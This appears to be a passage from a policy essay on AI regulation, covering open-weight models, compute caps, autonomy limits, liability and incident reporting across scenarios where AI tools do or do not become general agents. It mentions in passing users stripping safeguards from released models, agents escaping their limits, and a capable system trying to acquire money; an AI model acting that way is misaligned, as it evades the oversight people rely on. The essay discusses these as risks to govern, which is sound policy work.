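Regulation becomes harder if the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model, add a harness and remove the safeguards. Within hours of a chat model's release, some users will have turned it into an agent. The company can't withdraw the model or see what they do with it.

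AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025) argues that any guardrails would effectively disappear once a company released AGI widely, whether by choice or through a breach. It notes that Mark Zuckerberg said in early 2024 that Meta would build AGI and open-source it, and that representatives of the Chinese company DeepSeek later described a similar aim.

A rule that binds only closed models soon stops controlling what people can do if open models are only months behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the lag was about three months on average. If time horizons double every four months, a three-month lag means that closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can, and a six-month lag means 2.8 times as long. The difference for agents may be larger or smaller, because Epoch's estimate concerns general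 capability.

EU law exempts providers of open models from some paperwork unless the model presents a systemic risk. The EU's new product liability directive excludes free software supplied non-commercially. Aguirre opposes exempting open weights from safety requirements and wants regulators to assume that users will remove any safeguard they can. In the two-form example, this means judging the chat model before its release by what it can do as an agent.

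Supporters of open weights argue that they keep a few companies from controlling AI. Aguirre shares the worry about concentrated power but doubts that open models will prevent it. He points out in Keep The Future Human that Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate operating systems despite free alternatives. The comparison is imperfect, because free software runs most of the world's web servers, and a business can leave a supplier more easily if a free model is nearly as good as the supplier's.

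Regulators keep some options after a model is released. Large models need costly hardware, so many users will rent it from data centres, which can check their customers' identities. Agents need accounts with banks, email providers and shops, and those firms can apply the same limits to every agent, whatever model it uses. Before release, developers can also filter dangerous subjects out of the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did. These measures are less effective against a criminal who has private hardware and a stolen password.

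### Choosing rules without knowing who is right

The distinction between AI tools and AGI may fail, with tools becoming autonomous general systems regardless of deployment rules. It may instead hold for some years and then fail, or it may hold for the long term. The best strategy differs a good deal among these cases.

| Strategy | If the distinction fails | If it holds for a time | If it holds durably |
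|---|---|---|---|
| Cap computation | The most effective of the four, if countries cooperate | Gains time, but the cap must keep falling | Gives up useful tools for little benefit |
| Restrict autonomy only | Does little, because users rebuild the agents | Gains time, with the risk of an overhang | Does most of the necessary work |
| Regulate fields of use and make companies pay for harm | Reduces ordinary accidents, not loss of control | Helps, but adds little delay | May be enough |
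| Add no new rules | The most dangerous choice | Wastes the time available | Leaves ordinary harms to existing law |

People who think the distinction between tools and AGI fails should put little effort into defining tools, since exempting tools would only change what companies call their products. They have to either limit how capable any general model becomes or prepare for AGI. A limit strict enough to prevent AGI would also prevent some excellent assistants.

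If the distinction holds only for a time, the rules need to include a plan for when it ends. The AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo works, published one such plan in July. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan recommends an agreement between the major powers to stretch development over perhaps a decade instead of a year. If efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year during that decade, a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would have to fall to 4 × 10²⁶ after one year and 1.6 × 10²⁶ after two to hold capability steady. Few legislatures could pass a new law every year, so they would have to let a regulator change the figure.

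If AI tools remain distinct from AGI, governments can regulate AI much as they regulate other products. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, argues against a sudden leap in AI's power. On that view, the people who deploy AI have time to notice problems, and governments do better to strengthen defences than to restrict who may build a model. A compute cap would then prevent few disasters and might leave the remaining companies with less competition.

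Some measures are worth having in every case, such as requiring companies to report large training runs, serious incidents and near misses, which several laws now do in part. Reporting costs little compared with training and helps to show which assumption is right. If agents regularly escape their limits, or customers regularly turn chat models into agents, regulators will learn this before a disaster happens. Protecting employees who report concealment makes the companies' reports more believable.

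Limits on permissions are also useful whichever answer is right. A cap on an agent's payments limits fraud if AI remains an ordinary product, and it slows a more capable system that is trying to acquire money. The bank or data centre should enforce the limit, so that neither the agent nor its user can change it. Off-switches tested on running systems are useful in both cases too, as are repairs to weak software, which protect hospitals from human criminals as well as from AI.

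Liability backed by insurance belongs here too, provided that it depends on the harm done rather than the product's label. It makes a company pay for damage caused by its carelessness, whether the product is a chat assistant or an agent, and lets the company find the cheapest way to prevent that damage. Liability alone can't deal with the largest risks, so governments also need staff who can test models in the strongest harness available, and hiring them takes years under any assumption.

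A permanent exemption for anything sold as a "tool" is a poor choice in all three cases. If the distinction doesn't hold, or holds only for a time, developers can use the exemption to avoid the law. Even if the distinction lasts, a tool can still give dangerous advice or exploit a lonely user. Exemptions for tools are safer if they expire after a fixed period and the developer has to show again, with current harnesses, that the product should still be exempt.
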